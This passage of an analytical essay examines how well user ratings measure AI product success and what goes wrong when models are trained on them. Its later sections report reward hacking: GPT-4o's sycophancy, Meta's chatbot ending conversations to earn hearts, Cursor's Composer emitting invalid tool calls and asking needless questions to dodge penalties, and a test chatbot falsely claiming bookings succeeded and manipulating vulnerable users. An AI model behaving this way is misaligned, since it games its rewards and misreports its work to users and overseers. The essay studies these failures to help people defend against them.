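The developers reported their own task times, but recording how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken without AI. Users who are asked "Did this save you time?" have to make the harder estimate. The developers were experts with an average of five years on their projects, so expertise doesn't seem to prevent mistakes in that estimate.

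The 19% figure doesn't describe current tools. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that ten of the original developers had finished tasks about 18% faster with AI in a later experiment, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR considers this estimate unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. The 2025 trial still showed that people can be wrong about whether a tool helped them, as well as how much.

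People's answers also depend on which benefit the question asks about. In a survey of 349 technical workers that ran from February to April, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both can be true, because a researcher can use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, and the chart may have been barely worth making. The survey didn't measure outcomes, so it can't show which answers were accurate.

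Observers can misjudge results too. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used conversations between customer service agents and simulated customers, in which software could check whether the agent had made the right changes in a shop's or airline's database. Three people rated 150 of these conversations for satisfaction. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of all 150. A satisfying rating therefore gave almost no information about whether the task had succeeded.

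Real customers might have done better than these raters, since they know what they asked for. But in a separate set of maths tutoring conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10, 38.7% ended in a wrong answer. An AI judge that could see the customer's goal and the agent's actions did much better on the customer service tasks, where only 20.0% of the conversations it approved had failed, compared with 40.2% of all the conversations. The judge was also told to put task resolution and company policy first, so seeing the goal and actions may explain only part of its success.

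### Help that people like and may regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could leave people with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. They call this disempowerment. They used 1.5 million conversations to estimate how common it is, and more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to study how users rated such conversations. An AI model classified the conversations in both sets.

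Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average.

The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief still got above-average ratings. Most of these users showed no regret and kept believing it, so asking them again a month later might well get the same thumbs-up. Other users had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had written, and one of them wrote "it wasn't me". Those conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average.

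The low ratings partly result from the method, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret will probably press thumbs-down. Still, they suggest that ratings can reflect bad consequences once people recognise them. The high ratings are harder to interpret because people chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier was within one severity level of human labels in over 95% of cases, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

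Asking for feedback later can fix only some of these problems. It helps when the outcome takes time to appear, while an independent check helps when the user can't recognise failure. When people disagree about what counts as success, the company also needs to know what the user wanted.

### A validation procedure

A company can find out how well its ratings predict success by studying a small random sample of tasks closely:

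1. *Record the goal at the start.* The product asks the user for one sentence about what they want and how they will know that they have it. The company should choose the tasks at random and count refusals. If users choose, they may hold back certain tasks, as METR's developers did.
2. *Collect the ordinary rating.* The usual feedback prompt appears at the usual moment.
3. *Ask again later.* After days or weeks, the product shows the user their stated goal and the result, and asks whether they reached the goal. It should also ask whether the goal changed. An event is often a better trigger than a date. For code, it could be the first release that includes the agent's work.
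4. *Have someone else check.* With the user's permission, an independent person inspects the result itself, for example by running the program. They shouldn't see either of the user's answers, and the transcript alone isn't enough.
5. *Compare the rating with the outcome.*
6. *Repeat after every change to the product or the prompt.* Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating such checks whenever the system changes instead of at fixed intervals.

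The independent checker needs the user's later instructions as well as the original goal. In one example from *PersonaCUABench*, the test with simulated users, an older user wanted a fixed price confirmed before the agent sent anyone an offer. The agent stopped before sending one. The automatic check marked the task as failed because no offer had gone out, but the user rated it 5 out of 5. Stops that users had asked for accounted for 11.2% of the cases that lost points.

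Writing down a goal could make people rate more carefully. The company can test for this by comparing the ordinary ratings in the sample with those of users who weren't asked for a goal. It should also have some unrated tasks checked to see whether users who don't leave ratings succeed less often.

#### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose the company collects a rating and an independent check for 200 tasks, with these invented results:

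| | Goal met | Goal not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated good | 108 | 52 | 160 |
| Rated bad | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Users rated 160 of the 200 tasks good, for a satisfaction score of 80%, but they met their goals in only 120 (60%). Of the tasks rated good, 108 (67.5%) succeeded, which is only slightly better than the 60% the company would expect from tasks picked at random. A bad rating is more informative, since 28 of the 40 tasks rated bad (70%) had failed, compared with 40% of all tasks.

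The table's columns show that users rated 108 of the 120 successes (90%) and 52 of the 80 failures (65%) as good. Success therefore raises the chance of a good rating by 25 percentage points, so if the true success rate rises by 10 points, the satisfaction metric will rise by only 2.5 points.

If S is the success rate and M is the satisfaction metric, then

M = 0.90 × S + 0.65 × (1 − S), so S = (M − 0.65) / 0.25.

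With M at 80%, this gives the correct 60%. The company could use the formula to estimate success from the thousands of ratings it collects outside the sample. The estimate would be rough because, with 200 tasks, the 25-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. If the difference were 13 points, a 2-point rise in the metric would mean that success rose by about 15 points instead of 8.

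The formula also stops working when the product changes. Suppose a new version of the agent describes its results more confidently, and users now rate 75% of failures as good instead of 65%. If the true success rate stays at 60%, the metric rises to

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 84%,

and the old formula turns this into a success rate of 76%. The company would celebrate a 16-point improvement that never happened, which is why it has to repeat the check for each version.

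The later answers can explain the 52 tasks that users rated good although the independent check failed them. Suppose 30 of these users report after two weeks that they didn't reach their goal. They needed more time to notice the failure, so the company should ask its ordinary question later. Another 14 still believe they succeeded. Either they haven't noticed the failure or the checker misunderstood what they wanted, so someone should review each case. The last 8 changed their goal or told the agent to stop. Counting those 8 as successes raises the success rate from 60% to 64%.

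A rating that passes this check may still be too imprecise for an A/B test. Bodhwani and colleagues' AI judge ranked 25 agents in almost the same order as their real success rates. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, the judge ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. Companies usually compare versions that are about that close.

### Combining weak signals with one trusted signal

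Careful checks are too expensive to run on every task, but a product records many weak signals automatically. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) presents a way to interpret such signals if one of them, called the anchor, is trustworthy. The researchers applied the method to millions of Twitter users who received notifications about recommended tweets. Users could open a notification, reply, share the tweet, or press "See less often". The researchers chose that button as the anchor and assumed that nobody who pressed it had valued the notification.

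The idea is easiest to see with a coding agent. Suppose the anchor is that the user undoes all of the agent's changes within a day. Assume that this only happens when the task failed, and that users undo a share c of all failures, whatever else they did. For users who showed some behaviour B, such as running the program,

share who undo = c × share whose task failed,

so

share whose task failed = share who undo / c.

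If users undo 20% of failures, and 12% of those who ran the program undid the changes, then 12 / 20, or 60%, of their tasks failed. If 3% of those who didn't run it undid the changes, then 15% of their tasks failed. The company can use these failure rates to interpret B without asking anyone about it.

The validation sample can provide an estimate of c. If users had undone 16 of the 80 failures in the example above, c would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. The 60% failure rate could then be anywhere from about 42% to 100%, which is too imprecise to be reliable. But the comparison between the two groups doesn't depend on c, as long as c is the same for both. Milli and colleagues had no such sample, so they assumed that users valued half of all notifications. They point out that this assumption affects only the scale of the results.

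An anchor has to meet several conditions:

- *The company knows what it means.* Pressing "Favorite" on Twitter looks like a clear sign of value, but people also used it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Undoing the agent's work would be a poor anchor if developers often did it because their plans had changed.
- *It depends on success in every group of users.* If the agent only answered a question, there is nothing to undo, and the anchor carries no information about those tasks.
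- *It doesn't cause the other signals.* Someone who undoes the changes may then repeat the request. The company should only use signals from before the undo.
- *It means the same thing whatever came before it.* A full undo has to be as sure a sign of failure after a quick look as after an hour of testing.

The company also has to allow for anything that makes people more likely to use the anchor. In the coding example, users who ran the program were more likely to notice a failure. If 30% of tasks failed in both groups, and users undid 40% of the failures when they ran the program but only 10% when they didn't, the undo rates would be the same 12% and 3%. The company would then be wrong to conclude that running the program is a sign of failure.

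Milli and colleagues encountered this problem. People often clicked a notification before they pressed "See less often", probably because they needed to see what it was. When the model left out this connection, it estimated a 32% chance that someone who clicked had valued the notification, below the assumed starting point of 50%. With the connection included, the estimates were 65% for people who clicked, 84% for people who followed a link in the tweet, and 93% for people who replied.

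These results are plausible, but the researchers also used plausibility to judge whether the model was right. They recommend further checks, such as interviewing people about why they press a button, comparing the estimates with survey answers, and watching whether more users complain or leave once a company starts to optimise for the new measure. The coding company could run a stronger test than any of these by comparing the estimates with its independently checked tasks.

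### The charge of paternalism

Some people will object that a company is being paternalistic when it decides that a conversation was bad for a user who gave it a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues' own paper gives this objection some support. They acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a real wish to defer to the AI, and that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. They also argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, which seems to rule out a company doing it for them.

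The usual reply is that a later judgement is also the user's own. The shoppers who returned a television judged it by the same requirement as before, but they now knew one more fact. The company did not have to decide what they should want. A company that used only their first rating would also be making a choice, because it would be relying entirely on the judgement they made when they knew least.

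This reply works well when people change their minds because they learned something, but less well when only their mood or taste has changed, since there is then no obvious reason to prefer the rating they give two weeks later. Later ratings also have their own faults. People forget what the AI did, and they may rate good advice unfairly low because of bad luck, for example when a chatbot recommends a sensible investment and the market then crashes. A follow-up prompt should therefore ask for a new rating and for what the user has learned since the first one.

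The independent check is easier to defend for some goals than for others. If a developer wanted a program that runs, checking whether it runs doesn't impose anyone else's values. If someone wanted help deciding whether to leave their partner, no outside checker can establish that they reached their goal, so the company should rely on what the person thinks later. *Position* (2026), which calls immediate satisfaction an "incomplete and sometimes misleading proxy", suggests measuring longer-term outcomes such as regret, progress toward goals, self-regulation and relationships. The user still sets the standard for regret and for progress toward a stated goal. But the user may never have asked for better self-regulation, and a company that optimises for it without asking can fairly be accused of imposing its own values.

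Measuring the gap between users' early and late judgements doesn't override anyone's choices. The objection that a company is overriding its users becomes much stronger when it uses the results to withhold something they want. Before doing that, the company could tell users what it found and let them decide. For example, it could tell them that most people who sent a partner an unedited AI-written message later wished they hadn't.

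## What happens when a model is trained on user ratings

When a company trains a model on user ratings that mismeasure satisfaction, the error changes the product directly. The same error on a dashboard misleads readers but changes the product only if they act on it. Training makes highly rated responses more common, including those rated highly for reasons unrelated to the user's goal. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns more of the measured reward without doing more of what its designers wanted.

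### How a quick click becomes a habit of the model

Suppose a coding agent ends half of its tasks with a careful report of what it hasn't tested, and the other half with a short "All done!" Users who consider their ratings call 70% of the careful endings good, but only 50% of the short ones. The report makes people stop and read, so only 10% of its ratings are closing answers. After "All done!", users are already moving on, and 70% of the ratings are closing answers. In both cases, 90% of closing answers land on "good". By the mixture formula, the scores are

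careful report: 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 72%,

"All done!": 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 78%.

A reward model trained on these ratings will score "All done!" higher. If the company only displayed the ratings on a dashboard, it would see an average of 75% instead of the true 60%, with no other effect. Training on them also changes how often the agent uses each ending.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a standard form of training that rewards high scores but penalises moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to

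old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. The two endings start out equally common and their rewards differ by 0.06, so "All done!" becomes e^(0.06β) times as common as the careful report.

| β | Share of "All done!" | Measured score | Good among considered ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| 10 | 65% | 76% | 57% |
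| 50 | 95% | 78% | 51% |

The company sees its score rise by three points while the agent gets nine points worse.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a response either has some trait or doesn't, and the trait starts with probability p, light training changes that probability by about

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

With β at 10, this gives 10 × 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.15, which matches the rise from 50% to 65%. The formula compares responses to the same prompt, so some careless clicking does little harm. If users press "good" without thinking every Friday evening, whatever the agent wrote, those ratings don't favour one response over another. Careless clicking does more harm when the response itself affects how carelessly people click.

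### Random errors and errors that depend on the response

Now suppose that half of all ratings are coin flips, whichever ending the user saw. The careful report then scores 60% and "All done!" scores 50%. As in an A/B test, the noise halves the true difference of 20 points and makes it harder to detect. Random errors like these mainly slow learning down, and the reward model still learns to prefer the better ending.

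An experiment at Meta supports this. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators each judged which of two responses was more engaging. Before training on these judgements, a reward model picked the annotators' choice in 66.8% of the test pairs on which all three had agreed. This rose to 70.9% after training only on unanimous pairs, and to 71.0% after training on every pair with one of the three labels picked at random.

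The second training set was larger because it kept the pairs that annotators had disagreed about, and the extra data may have made up for the noise. The experiment also couldn't detect a bias that all three annotators shared, since the test labels would have contained it too.

Shared biases are the more serious problem, and the best-studied one is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and less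 common on the others.

Most of the training data for those reward models was general preference data, so the percentages may not hold for in-product ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a response that agrees with it. The newsletter Interconnects also suggested this as a probable cause of sycophancy. If the conjecture is right, it applies to every feedback prompt, since users rate responses to their own requests.

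### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

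OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update that increased sycophancy added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

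An added reward can weaken another one even if nobody changes the first. Suppose the main reward gives an honest response 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the honest response leads by

0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w.

When w is 0.2, the honest response leads by 0.08. The two responses tie when w is one third, and above that, training favours the flattering one. The main reward is higher for the honest response at every value of w.

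OpenAI's automated evaluations before the release generally looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. One measure in its A/B tests is the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings would probably do well on that measure whether or not it had become more useful.

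The account is candid, but it doesn't establish how much of the change came from the thumbs reward, because OpenAI combined several changes and hasn't published a comparison of the update with and without that reward. Users also choose when to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the episode is evidence about what people like but provides little evidence about how they answer a question at the end of a conversation.

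OpenAI has since described its changes only in general terms. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A few days later, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and cares more about whether users did what they came for than about time spent or clicks. That is the right goal, but the post doesn't explain how OpenAI measures it or how much weight thumbs ratings now have.

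The same post shows a new pop-up that asks people in long chats whether they would like a break. Its two buttons are labeled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Someone who just wants to stop has no neutral button to press, so OpenAI would be unwise to treat "This was helpful" as a rating. The post doesn't indicate that OpenAI does so.

### Meta's heart reactions

Meta has published a fuller experiment that changed only the weight of the user signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI chatbot user would give a response a "love" reaction, a heart added by pressing and holding the message. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, but the researchers selected their million training responses so that 10% had one.

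They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three used a helpfulness reward with weight 0.7 and a safety reward with weight 0.3, both based on paid annotators' judgements. The heart reward had a different weight in each version: 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
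| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase raised the chatbot's hearts from about 1,000 to about 1,280 per million responses. With the margin of error, the increase for that version is between 19% and 37%, and the increase for the version with weight 0.1 is between just under 1% and 19%. Helpfulness is the score from Meta's helpfulness reward model, so nobody checked whether users reached their goals less often.

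The "bye" messages are a clear case of reward hacking. Users tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so a heart was partly a sign that the conversation was ending. After training, the chatbot sometimes ended conversations itself. In one sample, it answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. In another, the version with the largest heart weight repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

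The goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the number of hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed, which some users may well have preferred. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The goodbyes matter because they are easy to count and clearly unhelpful, whereas a company could easily mistake misplaced cheerfulness for an improvement.

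Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the version with weight 0.3, because the version with weight 0.1 didn't repeat its goodbyes. That seems too lenient, since at weight 0.1 "bye" had already become almost three times as common and follow-up questions had fallen by half.

Meta's later work on AI characters reached a more cautious conclusion. Nie and colleagues call models of user signals "unsuitable for direct optimization" and describe several faults:

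- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. The reward model then favours long answers over questions.
- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict ratings by recognising the activity.
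- A reward model can also rely too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first fault would be especially harmful in a coding agent. A question such as "Should I keep the old login page?" can prevent an hour of wasted work, but few people would rate it.

### Cursor's real-time training

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, its own coding model, on user behaviour. Cursor releases a version, observes how users respond to it, converts their responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs a set of tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours. The post doesn't mention pop-up ratings, so it's unclear whether answers to "How did the agent do?" affect the reward.

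In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These would be worthwhile gains for a model that Cursor can update several times a day, but the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they are weaker evidence than an independent check of the code would be.

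Cursor also found two ways Composer earned better rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward.

Suppose that a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt is worth

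p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

On a task with a 30% chance of success, the expected reward is −0.4, so a broken call is the better choice. The same is true of every task with a chance of success below 50%. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The second problem was harder to see because asking clarifying questions is often good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but Composer still benefited from asking when it should have gone ahead. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

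This behaviour can make a satisfaction measure look better. Suppose an agent edits code in 100 tasks, of which 60 are easy and 40 are risky. Users keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones, so they keep 70% overall. If the agent instead asks a question in half of the risky tasks, it makes 80 edits and users keep 62 of them, or 77.5%, although the agent has finished fewer tasks.

If a company trains an agent only on rated sessions, and the most frustrated users close the window without rating, the agent gets no negative reward for those sessions. A behaviour that leads users to dismiss the rating prompt instead of giving a bad rating would then look like an improvement.

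None of the three companies' cases isolates the effect of people answering a pop-up just to close it. OpenAI and Meta used ratings that people volunteered, and Cursor describes signals from users' behaviour. In Meta's and Cursor's cases, the model clearly learned to exploit how the company collected or scored feedback. In OpenAI's case, training probably rewarded the model for agreeing with users. Training on ratings from a pop-up that many people answer just to close it would carry the same kind of risk, but these cases can't show how large that risk would be.

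### Why companies want to learn from users

Companies have good reasons to use these signals despite the risks. Annotators follow written guidelines and judge responses to requests they didn't make. They can't know whether an edit suits a developer's project, or whether a stranger found a joke funny. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a developer's computer is much easier than simulating the developer. Han and colleagues argue that companies should learn from users directly because annotators often don't share real users' goals and values.

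Meta's reward model also predicted users' reactions well. Han and colleagues used it to score the responses of ten earlier versions of the chatbot to 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts each had produced in A/B tests. None of the ten had been trained directly to earn hearts, so this result alone couldn't show whether the predictions would remain accurate once Meta trained a model to score well.

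The reward model's predictions seem to have remained fairly accurate. Its average score rose by 18% for the version with weight 0.1 and by 33% for the one with weight 0.3, while hearts actually increased by 9.7% and 28%. Yet helpfulness fell in both versions, so hearts were an incomplete guide to what users needed. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, and they recommend using it only alongside other checks.

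They chose hearts partly because hearts were correlated with later use. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. People who already like a chatbot probably give it more hearts, which could explain the correlation. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the largest increase in the share of hearts in the experiment was only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds by about 0.02%.

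Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue instead that models get away with less reward hacking when real people are trying to get work done, and that every attempt becomes a bug report. This is plausible for failures that users can see, such as a sudden fall in the number of edits, but much less reassuring for failures they can't see.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In one test, a small chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In a separate test with a therapy chatbot, only 2% of the users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise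 those users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while it treated the other 98% appropriately. An average over all users can therefore hide serious harm to a few. Language models played all the users, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in a real product.

### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to keep user ratings as a separate reward with a small weight, so that they can't easily outweigh accuracy or safety. Meta's experiment supports this, since helpfulness fell by about 5% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. But more than half of the increase in goodbyes occurred even at the lower weight, so a small weight limits the damage but doesn't correct the error.

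A minimum score may work better than a weighted sum. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only among responses that already score well on helpfulness. In the earlier example with rewards like OpenAI's, requiring a main reward of at least 0.9 would exclude the flattering response, however many thumbs-up ratings it got. They haven't tested this, and it would work only if the main reward gives flattering responses low scores.

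Meta's later project uses its models of user signals only to help rank candidate responses for its training data. In one version, the reward model scored the new responses higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time in user conversations, but only 43.7% in internal ones. In the A/B test, one engagement measure hardly changed and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now limit how far training can go by trying to keep the rate at which new responses score higher below 65%. The main reward in that version came from annotators, so replacing users with annotators doesn't remove the risk of over-optimisation.

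If a company knows which behaviour its ratings wrongly favour, it can subtract a penalty for it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a behaviour more common. For the two endings in the first example, that penalty is 0.06, equal to the unfair advantage of "All done!" The company also needs software that can detect the behaviour reliably. Shapira and colleagues warn that the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by producing flattery that the software doesn't recognise.

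Filtering out suspect ratings may not be enough if the filter misses some closing answers. In the first example, discarding half of the closing answers leaves the careful report at 71.1% and "All done!" at 71.5%, so training would still favour the worse ending. A filter can also create the kind of gap that Cursor found, because a discarded session carries no penalty.

Filters based on the content of responses had mixed results too. Han and colleagues tried to remove hearts that rewarded unsafe responses, but this barely reduced their reward model's bias against appropriate refusals. Williams and colleagues had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

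Shuffling the buttons is more promising, because it turns closing answers that depend only on position into random noise, half of it "good". The careful report then scores

0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 68%,

and "All done!" scores

0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 50%.

With this correction, training favours the better ending. But if most considered ratings are good, responses that attract many answers given just to close the prompt will look worse than they are.

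A company still needs independent checks of whether users met their goals, on a random sample of tasks that it never trains on. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 50% takes about 380 checked tasks per version, which is practical for a major release but not for one every five hours. A company that updates its model that often could run the full check less frequently and compare the current version with one from several weeks earlier, so that small declines add up. If it tries many versions and keeps whichever does best on the same tasks, it will gradually favor versions that happen to suit those tasks, so it should replace the tasks regularly.

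These checks can give an overall rate but miss the behaviour behind it, so release tests should look for the particular behaviours that the ratings might reward. General benchmarks aren't enough. Williams and colleagues found that their most harmful chatbots often scored about the same as before the training on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to the training sometimes improved the test scores without removing much of the harm. The researchers recommend inspecting conversations like those in the training data.

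For a coding agent, the company could count how often each new version asks a question, declines to edit, reports success, or ends the conversation, then read a sample of the sessions behind any change. It should also test whether the agent reports tool failures that the user can't see. If the ratings are good but testers think something is wrong, the company should find out why before it releases the model.
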